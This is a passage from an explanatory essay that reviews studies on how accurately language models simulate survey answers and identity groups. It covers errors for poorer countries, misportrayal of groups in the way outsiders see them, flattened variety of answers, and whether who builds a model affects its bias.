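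*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in predictions about individuals. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, gave four models a long list of facts about each person, and asked the models to predict that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a conventional regression.

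The models also made countries look too much alike. Adjusted for income, health and other circumstances, real satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were much more satisfied than the models predicted, and Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were much less satisfied.

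One of the models' errors was to predict that income makes nearly the same difference to satisfaction in poorer and richer countries, when it makes a bigger difference in poorer ones. The models may have learned how money and happiness go together mainly from people who have money, which would explain this error. In the formula for estimating an absent group's opinion, that would mean P(V | b) was learned from the wrong people.

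Language models can do worse than simple methods even in well-documented countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two openly available models against a survey of 30 European countries. Averaging the survey answers of a country's neighbors gave better estimates of that country's answers than the models did. Changing the answer format could even reverse the models' ranking of countries.

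### Swapped names and flipped figures

Powdthavee and Geiger also varied the information in their prompts. The table gives the average error in percentage points when a prompt contained only the country's name, and when it also included how many people there had said they would pay.

| Model | Name only | Name and people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
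| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Predictions were most accurate when Claude or Llama was given the population's own survey answers. The same answers made GPT-4o mini and Gemini less accurate, because these two models weighted them too heavily. They predicted that people's guesses about others would be about 15 points lower than their answers about themselves, but the real difference averaged 29 points.

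The researchers then put false information in the prompts. If half or fewer of a country's people were willing to pay, they changed the figure to 75%, and if more were willing, to 15%. This raised the average error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's error rose by 0.8, which could be chance. Every model's error changed by less than a point when the researchers put a poor country's name on a rich country's figures, or the reverse, and when they swapped high and low GDP.

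Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models worked from the figures and didn't simply recall facts about each country. The evidence mostly supports them, but Claude's result is odd because removing the figure for people's willingness raised its error by 1.5 points, and a badly wrong figure should have raised it at least as much. Recall is also hard to rule out, because the survey's results came out in February 2024 and three of the four models have training data from after that date.

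If the country's name really makes no difference when a prompt is full of figures, a lack of text about each particular country can't explain the link with internet use. More likely, the model does badly in poor countries because it applies a general rule about how people see their neighbors that fits those countries less well. Scarcity could still be the underlying cause if the model learned the rule mostly from text about rich countries. But adding a few thousand pages about one country might then do little good, because the model would need text about many places where people live in similar circumstances.

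### A good score with a large error

African surveys don't fit a simple story in which accuracy falls with internet use. Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries, was among the datasets that the best models predicted well in Hu and colleagues' benchmark. Their score is roughly

S = 100 × (1 − D(model) / D(even split)),

where D is the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8 across the whole benchmark. Giving it room to reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5, which is discouraging for the idea that more careful inference can make up for missing text.

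A model can score higher on this scale in one country than in another even though its error there is larger. Suppose people's answers are very lopsided in Ghana and more evenly divided in Norway, so that assuming an even split gets 50% of answers wrong in Ghana and 30% in Norway. A model that gets 25% wrong in Ghana and 18% wrong in Norway scores 50 in Ghana and 40 in Norway.

This may help explain why Afrobarometer looks much worse in the researchers' analysis of raw errors. After they adjusted for which model made each prediction and how divided people were, errors were larger on Afrobarometer than on almost every other dataset, and 11 percentage points larger than on a collection of American opinion polls. That analysis also included many weaker models, which could be another reason for the difference. Either way, a benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a model describes Ghanaians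 as accurately as Americans.

### Groups within Singapore

The people missing from training data are often a group within a country, and a national average can hide how inaccurate a model is for them. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They divided people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and had models predict each group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 got 57.4% right for groups defined by two characteristics, such as age and religion. Seven smaller models averaged 45%. The table shows how often those models were right for each age and ethnicity. A dash means too few people in the group took part.

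| Age | Malay | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | – | – | 48.9% |
| 25–34 | 41.2% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| 35–44 | 38.1% | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| 45–54 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 43.1% |
| 55–64 | 39.7% | – | 45.0% |
| 65 and over | – | – | 44.8% |

The models did best on young Chinese Singaporeans and worst on Malays aged 35 to 44, but they did about equally well on all three ethnic groups at ages 45 to 54. They also did better on men than on women. Fine-tuning on survey answers raised average accuracy by 17 points. After fine-tuning, accuracy in this table was lowest for Malays aged 55 to 64.

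Being a minority in Singapore doesn't explain the results for religion. The models were right 49.4% of the time for Chinese Protestants and 48.6% for Chinese people with no religion. They were about as accurate for Chinese Buddhists (44.4%), the largest religious group among the Chinese respondents, as for Malay Muslims (44.0%). Perhaps Protestants and people with no religion have more in common with the people who write most English text, but the study didn't test this.

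Some of the gap between ethnic groups may come from the survey's sample sizes and not from the models. The survey included 41 Malays aged 35 to 44 and 271 Chinese people of the same age. Suppose that in each group, 25% would choose one answer and 20% would choose the runner-up. The true favorite would beat the runner-up about 68% of the time in a random sample of 41 and about 89% of the time in a sample of 271, counting a tie as half a win. A model that always named the true favorite would therefore look much less accurate for the Malays.

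Tan and colleagues found that the most common answer won by similar margins in small and large groups, but the problem remains because the same margin is less reliable in a smaller sample.

A newer model was also inaccurate for Singapore. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 much fuller descriptions of the same 2,012 people, listing 14 characteristics for each. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated people gave the same answers as their real counterparts about 40% of the time. Their average answers were moderately close to the real ones, but some were far off. Real Singaporeans rated divorce at 4.1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while the simulated ones rated it at 6.0 or 6.2, depending on whether the model received the survey in pieces or all at once.

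### Groups that are close to the average

A model can predict a group's answers well without any information about the group if the group's opinions are close to the average. Da Silva and colleagues checked how much of models' accuracy this could explain. They divided survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They compared models' answers with real ones on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust.

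The models' median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the survey's overall average did at least as well in 157 of 164 tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the average was calculated from the real answers, which the models didn't see. It still shows that a model could score around 0.83 without capturing any differences between the groups.

The researchers therefore also tested whether models keep groups the right distance apart. Suppose a village's fishers and boatbuilders have similar opinions, and its officials have very different ones. In a model's answers, the boatbuilders should also be close to the fishers and far from the officials. For every pair of groups, the researchers measured how far apart the two groups' answers were in the survey and in the model's output, then calculated the correlation between these distances. The median correlation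 was only about 0.06, as mentioned in the discussion of fine-tuning. Noise in the survey probably explains some of that, since dividing people by seven characteristics at once leaves few people in many groups.

Most models made the groups too similar. In 9 of 52 tests, models without fine-tuning made the groups too different, and the correlation was above 0.1 in only one of those nine. Making a model's answers vary more between groups therefore doesn't ensure that the right groups will differ.

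So a group's accuracy figure partly measures how typical the group's opinions are. If a model has learned equally little about two groups, the one with more typical opinions will look better represented. This could also explain part of the pattern across countries, if people in poorer and less connected countries have opinions further from the model's usual answers.

### What internet use stands in for

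None of these studies counted how much text each group had contributed to a corpus. Powdthavee and Geiger relied on internet use and income as stand-ins, as did Pataranutaporn and colleagues. Internet use is a rough stand-in because it measures the share of people online, not how much they write. Nearly everyone in Iceland and the United States is online, but Americans have written far more of the web. A country where people post in English may also be much easier for a model to describe than an equally connected country where people post in a language that few models handle well.

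A rough stand-in can make a real effect look weak, so the 8% to 24% may understate how much scarcity matters.

It could also be smaller, because poorer and less connected countries differ in other ways that affect the measured error. One is the quality of the survey. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 3 points everywhere, while a survey is typically off by 1 point in a rich country and 4 points in a poor one, where interviewers may have to work from an old census and translate the questions into several languages. If the two kinds of error are independent, the typical gap between the model and the survey is

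√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 points in the rich country, and √(3² + 4²) = 5 points in the poor one.

The model would seem considerably worse in the poor country despite being equally good in both.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closer to testing whether missing information causes the errors. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied with life than people in most other regions. This substantially reduced the model's errors for sub-Saharan Africa, though a gap remained. It also changed the model's predictions for countries that the added text didn't mention, including some in Latin America. But the improvement is weak evidence about the cause, because a hint about the right answer should reduce errors regardless of what caused them.

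A better experiment would train two copies of a small model, one of them without a particular group's writing, and compare their errors on a survey of that group. Poverty, language and survey quality would be the same for both copies, so they couldn't explain a difference. This would test the effect of scarcity directly, though the result might not carry over to larger models.

### Groups that surveys miss too

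To measure a model's accuracy for a group, researchers need the group's real answers. Groups missing from training data are often missing from surveys too, for some of the same reasons, such as living far from cities, speaking a language that few outsiders know, or having good reason to avoid interviewers. This selection problem makes accuracy hardest to check for the groups where models are most likely to fail.

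The dashes in the Singapore table are a mild example. The models did relatively badly on both older people and ethnic minorities, but the table has no results for Malays or Indians over 65 because Tan and colleagues required at least 30 respondents per group. Hu and colleagues required at least 300 respondents per group in their African data, and didn't test combinations such as older women because the samples would have been too small.

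Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that the survey behind their 64-country comparison probably underrepresents linguistic minorities and people without internet access. They suggest that this may explain why errors were larger in poorer countries. It could equally hide errors. Suppose 70% of a country's people are online, and a model misses their answers by an average of 5 points but misses everyone else's by 15. The average miss is

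0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 points.

If only 5% of the people in the survey are offline, the measured figure is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.5 points.

Survey organizations can give the few offline respondents extra weight, but this helps only if those respondents resemble the people interviewers never reached. If surveys miss more people in poorer countries, the real decline in accuracy could be steeper than the measured one.

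Published survey results also add to the text about a group that later models can learn from. A group with survey answers to compare a model's answers against is therefore already a little less absent from the training data than a group without them.

Where there is no survey, researchers can at least compare models with each other. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models place 80 political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 scales from −10 to +10. For each position, Gara published the median of the available ratings, or a range where raters disagreed sharply. The models rated parties rather than ordinary people's opinions, but data was similarly scarce, because many important parties in the region never publish a manifesto and the usual expert surveys barely cover them.

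Overall, the models' ratings agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on some of the issues most specific to the region. Two models' ratings differed by an average of 1.3 points on Palestinian rights, 3.2 on pan-Arabism (solidarity among Arab peoples across borders), and 4.0 on sharing power between religious communities, though the last figure is based on only 11 parties.

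Gara emphasizes that the models can agree and still be wrong, because they learned from overlapping text and may share its mistakes. In one check, a model rated parties again using their own charters, speeches and other documents. Its new ratings differed from its old ones by an average of 3.7 points, while the typical difference between models was only about 2 points. The nine models may therefore be agreeing on a secondhand account of the parties, and their ratings might change if they used the parties' own documents.

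Disagreement between models can be a useful warning, but it doesn't always mean that they lack information. One scale measured whether a party was for or against the regime. For Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that overthrew Syria's government and now rules the country, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered between +7 and +8. Most had the same facts but differed over whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one. Gara plans to have people rate the parties too, but expects this to be hardest for defunct parties and those in war zones, where the data are scarcest.

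As in the fishing village, a small survey could reveal whether a model is badly wrong about a group, but choosing people at random is the hard part. If a group has no census, no addresses and no language in common with the interviewers, there is no list to draw names from, and the people easiest to reach are likely to be those most like people outside the group.

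## Does the model describe a group as its members do or as outsiders do?

Accuracy tests usually compare a model's answers with those of a group's members. They can show that a model is wrong about the group, but not whether it is repeating what outsiders think. To find that out, researchers have to ask outsiders too.

For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) paid 3,200 people in the United States to write answers in their own words, 200 for each of 16 identities. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Half of each 200 had the identity and answered for themselves. The other half didn't have it, and wrote what they imagined someone with that identity would say.

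In July and August 2023, the researchers had four models write 100 answers per question for each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Some questions asked what it is like to have the identity in America today. Others asked about political topics on which the groups differ, such as immigration, or set annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive.

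After removing words like "woman" that give the identity away, the researchers compared the answers in three ways. They counted shared words and word pairs, converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed each answer on a five-point scale (for example, how hard it makes life sound). Each method gave two measures, such as the distance to the average human answer and the distance to the closest one. The six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity and question. The researchers counted a comparison as misportrayal if the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members'.

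On the topic of living with an identity, this happened in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per group, and it happened in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The annotation tasks showed no such effect, because members and outsiders wrote much the same things, as did the models whichever identity they played.

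In one answer about immigration, the model wrote as a person with impaired vision who might be unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border" or read statistics. Most sighted Americans haven't observed those nuances either, and blind people read statistics with screen readers. The prompt also gave color blindness as an example of impaired vision, which doesn't prevent people from seeing a border.

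The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The six measures all score the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is far from 23 separate experiments. Members' and outsiders' answers often didn't differ significantly, and in those cases a model's being closer to one set means little. The difference was clearer for Black people and Black women, who weren't among the groups with the highest counts.

Some of the outsiders may also have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers about living with an identity and judged that 8 of the 100 people imitating women had probably used one, but none of the 100 women had. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 outsiders and 2 members. The researchers left these answers in. A model's answers will resemble chatbot text, and even a few chatbot-written answers can badly distort a measure based on the closest match, so part of the effect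 for these two groups could be one chatbot resembling another. Nobody checked the sets for White people or people with impaired vision.

### Who uses the label

Language models misportray even White Americans, who have written a large part of the English-language web, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal depends on who names the identity. White people rarely mention their race because they think of it as the norm, so the words "a White person" often come from somebody else. Mentions of blind and non-binary people also often come from outsiders, but because outsiders discuss these groups so much.

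Suppose a corpus contains a million texts. White people wrote 800,000 of them, and one in 1,000 of those mentions being White. Other people wrote the remaining 200,000, and one in 50 of those mentions White people. The label appears in 800 texts by White people and 4,000 by others. White people wrote four fifths of the corpus but only a sixth of the texts that contain the label, which are the texts most similar to a prompt that uses it.

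This explanation is a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues didn't count who uses these labels in any corpus. It also doesn't obviously explain why White people did so much better on the political questions. Perhaps a model draws on text about immigration when asked about immigration, but on text about Whiteness when asked about being White.

### Names, interviews and instructions

People's names appear next to their own writing more often than demographic labels do. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced labels with names, so that "a Black man" became "Darnell Pierre". This often brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members wrote, though not all the way, and it failed for Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and women, which fits poorly with the hypothesis, since it predicts that White people should benefit too. No name indicates that someone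 is blind or non-binary, so names can't help with two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested persona wording more systematically, using five open models and nine kinds of prompt. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person, or continued an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. Each also identified the person by a label, a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a surname and title.

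When the models wrote self-descriptions, names and the interview format both reduced the number of words that set a group apart from White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black people and "heritage" for most other groups. They also stopped some models from switching out of English, which those models did almost only when playing Hispanic people. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped.

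None of this shows that the self-descriptions became more like real ones, because the researchers didn't collect any. They did compare answers to opinion surveys with real people's. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average error of 0.14 with most prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format reduced it to 0.12 when it used labels, but not when it used names. So a name may make a persona less stereotyped without making its opinions more accurate. White personas had the largest errors and Black personas the smallest, another sign that having written a lot of text doesn't guarantee a good portrayal. (Names can also mislead. One model turned a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname the researchers had picked as typical of Black Americans, into a history enthusiast from Paris.)

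A prompt can also explicitly ask for a member's view. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to rate Straattaal, a way of speaking that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds in Dutch cities. Some prompts requested a member's perspective, some an outsider's, and some neither. Answers from a member's perspective were less biased on most attributes. When the prompt specified no perspective, answers about the typical speaker's age and gender, and about the speech itself, were less biased than answers from an outsider's perspective.

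This suggests that models have learned more than one account of the group and that wording affects which one they produce. But a model's account isn't necessarily accurate when it answers as a member. When answering as members, all seven models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch, although people generally rate standard languages higher. The models' ratings may exaggerate the pride of Straattaal speakers.

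That is the closest recent work to the 2023 experiment. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison, with real members and real outsiders, on 2026 models. A current model might no longer apologize for being unable to see the border, but we don't know whether its answers are closer to what blind people say or to what sighted people think blind people would say.

### When the identity becomes the subject

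A model can describe a group favorably and still describe it as an outsider would. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three older models write social media posts as people who were blind, deaf, autistic or depressed, had cerebral palsy, or had an unspecified disability. Each model wrote 360 posts, which the researchers compared with posts by disabled people on Reddit. The Reddit posts often described serious difficulties and expressed strong negative emotions. The models tended to leave these out and write uplifting posts instead. They also associated careers and entertainment more with personas whose prompts didn't mention a disability.

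Disabled people have long complained about stories in which they exist mainly to inspire others, and the models' posts resemble those stories. But people often go to Reddit when they want help, so the real posts may be gloomier than disabled people's lives generally are. The study also included no posts by non-disabled people imitating disabled people, so it can't show directly that the models were reproducing an outsider's account.

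*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examines what queer personas talk about. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked where it worked while playing a man, it described ten years as an engineer at a factory in the Midwest. When it played a queer man, it described working as a librarian at a community center and praised the center for being inclusive.

The researchers repeated this with several open models in settings such as renting a home and seeing a doctor. When the larger models played patients, references to the patient's gender or sexuality were 42 to 81 percentage points more common for queer personas than for others. Real doctors may similarly treat a trans patient's unrelated injury as something to do with being trans, a habit known as "trans broken arm syndrome".

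A separate, small language model judged which answers contained such references. The study also compared queer personas with other personas rather than with real queer people, who may well mention their sexuality more often than straight people do. Even so, it is hard to believe that real patients would differ by 81 points.

### Answers that vary too little

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's, for all four models and nearly every identity and measure. This result was much more consistent than the one on misportrayal. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When playing non-binary people, the models' answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant described using both "he" and "they" and called this "a bit complicated".

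Researchers have found the same flattening in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-sol play 640 invented South Koreans, each with a written background. As each persona, the model answered three survey questions on environmental policy, choosing two of the eight or nine options for each question. The table shows how often two people, or two personas, of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two options.

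| Question | Real people | GPT-6-sol | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to solve environmental problems | 3.7% | 46.3% | 2.8% |
| How to respond to climate change | 5.3% | 46.7% | 3.6% |
| Which climate technology to support | 7.6% | 46.9% | 3.6% |

People who matched on all four characteristics agreed only a little more often than if they had picked at random. On the first question, the people surveyed used all 36 possible pairs and the personas used 19, though there were more people than personas. The answers from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, were even less varied, matching between 51% and 93% of the time.

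Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol always pick its most likely answer, which makes matches more common. But in a simpler version of the survey with two options per question, letting the model choose more randomly left its average error unchanged at 31 points. In that version, nearly all the personas preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, while real people split 61 to 39.

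*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which current models played real people whose reading had been measured. In a task about where to break lines of text, results varied 8 to 20 times less across the personas than across the real people. Claude Opus made the same choice in every trial, whoever it was playing.

### The right answers from the wrong people

A simulation can also get the percentages right on every question and still contain nobody who resembles a real member of the group. Suppose half of a village opposes closing the fishery and distrusts the ministry, while the other half supports the closure and trusts the ministry. If all the simulated opponents trust the ministry and all the simulated supporters distrust it, the simulation has the right split on both questions, but no real villager holds either combination of views.

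Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point, and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. Their score is

*G* = *d*(real to simulated) / *d*(real to other real),

where *d* is the distance that 95% of the real people fall within. A second sample of real people scores 1, and a higher score means that the simulation has left some people out.

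The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, without making a person's answers fit together, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than every model. The program had an unfair advantage because its percentages came from the same people it imitated. So the researchers also corrected the models' answers to match the real percentages on each question, which improved the scores only to between 1.13 and 1.23.

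Simulating more people didn't solve the problem either. Three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones. More capable models, including GPT-5.4, mostly scored somewhat better than cheaper ones, but their simulated people also clustered more tightly around typical sets of answers. More reasoning before each answer had a similar effect.

Some models had the opposite problem on one of the surveys and produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Kumagae and Kaneko compare this to misportrayal. However, they had no answers from outsiders, so the strange combinations may have been errors rather than an outsider's idea of the group.

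*Answering the persona, not the person* helps explain how a simulation's answers can vary overall but differ little within each group. In the study, Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as 14,000 real Europeans, then compared the results with what those people had said. The characteristics in the prompt, which included personal values as well as demographics, accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

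The study's figures imply that Gemini's answers varied about 89% as much as people's overall, but only about a third as much among personas with the same profile. For GPT-5-mini, the within-profile figure was about a fifth. Both models exaggerated how much a profile determines a person's opinions, and this made up for much of the missing disagreement within each group. A test that measures only the overall spread could therefore miss most of the flattening.

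The models relied heavily on whichever characteristic was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential characteristic, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

### What narrows the range

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the training objective, because it rewards likely text. But a model gets the lowest penalty by matching the shares of opinion in its corpus, as the fishing village example showed, so the objective alone shouldn't remove minority views. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a model close enough to the minimum penalty can't be very wrong about how diverse the text is, and that training on example answers can bring diversity closer to the right level, whether it starts too high or too low.

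Post-training is a more likely cause. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through its stages of training and had it play people from 12 countries. The study divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the right amount of variation. Before post-training, the model scored 1.22, so its answers varied too much. After the first stage of post-training, which used example conversations, the score fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Later stages hardly changed the score. The other post-trained models also scored below 1, including GPT-5.4-mini at 0.65.

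Some of the extra variety before post-training is not useful. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that models without post-training gave many more invalid answers, and that their valid answers were unstable. But other tests also found more variety before post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked two versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 factual questions ten times each. The version without post-training gave about nine distinct answers per question, and the post-trained version gave fewer than four, which may be an improvement for factual questions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models matched human behavior better before post-training in almost every comparison, and that the gap grew with each generation of Qwen models.

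One reason may be that developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that people tend to choose the more conventional answer even when both are equally correct. A model that learns this preference perfectly will still be too conventional.

Ku and colleagues found that post-training doesn't always narrow the range of answers. In their Taiwanese survey, removing the safety training from two models raised the variance of gpt-oss's answers from 85% to 90% of the human figure but lowered Gemma 3's from 67% to 45%. The answers of a conventional statistical model, which has no post-training, had 72% of the human variance. Predictions usually vary less than the things they predict. If 60% of the people with each profile would say yes, the best single guess for everybody is yes, so the predictions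 leave out the 40% who would not.

A model probably can't recover the missing 40% by answering more randomly. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. At temperature *T*, a model picks each token with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its original probability. Raising *T* from 1 to 1.4 increases a 10% chance to about 17% if there is only one alternative, but it also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely at every step. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's choice of words became as varied as people's only when the temperature reached 1.4, and by then it was writing gibberish. It still fell short on the other three measures of variety.

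Higher temperatures have made little difference in newer models either. Kumagae and Kaneko tried settings from 0.1 to 1.5, and no model's score changed by more than 0.033. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in a model trained on survey answers, fewer than 4% of its answers changed. If a model assigns almost all the probability to one answer for a 40-year-old Nigerian woman, a little more randomness will rarely produce a different one.

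That model was the most accurate in Ziaei's study, but it also gave the clearest example of answers for a scarce group varying too little. Its answers varied half as much as people's overall and 70% to 87% as much for the Western countries, but only 11% as much for Nigeria. Its training had contrasted people from different demographic groups who disagreed, which may have taught it to exaggerate how much demographics matter. Training on survey data can also make answers more varied. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), it brought the spread of answers closer to the real one, though the distributions still differed significantly from people's on almost all of the 22 questions.

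The prompt also contributes to flattening. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that flattening comes from treating identity as a fixed property of a persona. The same person may talk differently to a boss and to a sister, and a longer persona description is still fixed across those situations. Jang and colleagues' results fit this argument. GPT-6-sol's average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 when a life story was added to those facts.

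Those life stories were invented, though, so they contained no information about how real South Koreans differ. Park and colleagues prompted the model with two-hour interviews with the people it was simulating, and this did make the simulated people less alike. Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, and don't need them to represent anyone, don't need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety by giving models random hobbies and pets, and star signs also worked well on one model.

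## Does it matter who builds the model?

Many people think it matters who builds a model, because builders from outside a group don't know what its members would find false or insulting. They therefore don't look for it, and nobody on the team tells them. For example, if a simulated blind person apologized for being unable to observe the border, a blind tester would probably laugh and report a bug, while a sighted tester might let the answer pass or even find it thoughtful.

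Others think that what a model writes depends on its data and training procedure, not on who writes the code. If two teams train the same architecture on the same text with the same settings, they get much the same model, even if one team is twelve Black women and the other is the mostly white team that Liv described. A model trained on a corpus full of outsiders' accounts of a group will learn those accounts, even if a member of the group trains it.

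These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose we knew every decision that went into a model. Then

P(output | decisions, builders) = P(output | decisions),

so learning who the builders were wouldn't help us predict what the model writes. But the builders made the decisions. Their identity matters if people from different backgrounds would have decided differently, and if those decisions change the output.

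### Where builders could make a difference

At least five kinds of decision could depend on who makes them:

- *Choosing the data.* Somebody decided to filter C4 with a list of forbidden words that includes a word gay men use about each other. A gay engineer would have been more likely to object.
- *Writing the instructions.* The author of a persona prompt decides whether a Black character brings up race in every conversation.
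- *Choosing the raters.* Post-training often relies on people's judgments of which answers are better, and developers decide whom to ask.
- *Testing.* Somebody decides which groups to test a model on and what counts as a failure.
- *Deciding to build it at all.* Deas and colleagues cited a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that didn't answer in their dialect. A team that included such users might have dropped the idea of a dialect chatbot before collecting any data.

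A single member of the group can probably help most in testing. Suppose a sighted tester has a 2% chance of noticing a particular mistake about blindness, and a blind tester has a 50% chance. It would then take 35 sighted testers to match one blind tester (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%), and more if the sighted testers tend to miss the same things.

### The programmer experiment

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programmers' backgrounds affect the bias of what they build. The study predates chatbots like ChatGPT and involved about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80% did the task as graded homework for an intensive course at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers. Overall, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were White, 15% were Indian, and about 5% were Black or Latino.

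Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a math test from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. The data came from an international survey of adults' skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who weren't in its training data but whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions.

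The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

1. The control group got training data with a realistic flaw, which was that the people in it weren't a representative sample. (Employers often have this problem, because they only see how well the people they hired perform.)
2. Another group got data without this flaw.
3. A third got the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
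4. The last got the flawed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

Within each group, the researchers also varied how much the engineers stood to gain from accurate predictions. To check for discrimination, they had the programs score pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. They gave the engineers an implicit association test, meant to detect unconscious associations between gender and careers.

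Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data was good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias, but most engineers didn't follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who got only the reminder.

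There was no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit bias wrote less biased programs. This result is more informative about gender than about race, because only about 5% of the 400 engineers, or 20 people, were Black or Latino. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about five Black or Latino engineers.

A more important limitation is that the researchers had already made most of the decisions in the list above. They chose the task, the data and the test, and the engineers couldn't collect better data or refuse to build the program. So the experiment is good evidence that a programmer's identity makes little difference to bias once somebody else has made those choices. It doesn't show whether women would have chosen different data, which is what we would most like to know, since the data mattered most.

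### Different mistakes are better than the same mistakes

The engineers' backgrounds did matter when their predictions were combined. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly within genders, so two men's programs tended to be wrong about the same people. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

To see why, suppose that two programs' errors both have variance σ², and that the correlation between them is *r*. The variance of the average error is

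(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + *r*) / 2.

Averaging two programs with a hypothetical correlation *r* of 0.8 leaves 90% of the original variance, while an *r* of 0.2 leaves 60%. With *n* programs, the remaining share is [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*, which approaches *r* as *n* grows. Averaging a thousand programs with a correlation of 0.8 would still leave about 80% of the variance, so it would do worse than averaging two with a correlation of 0.2.

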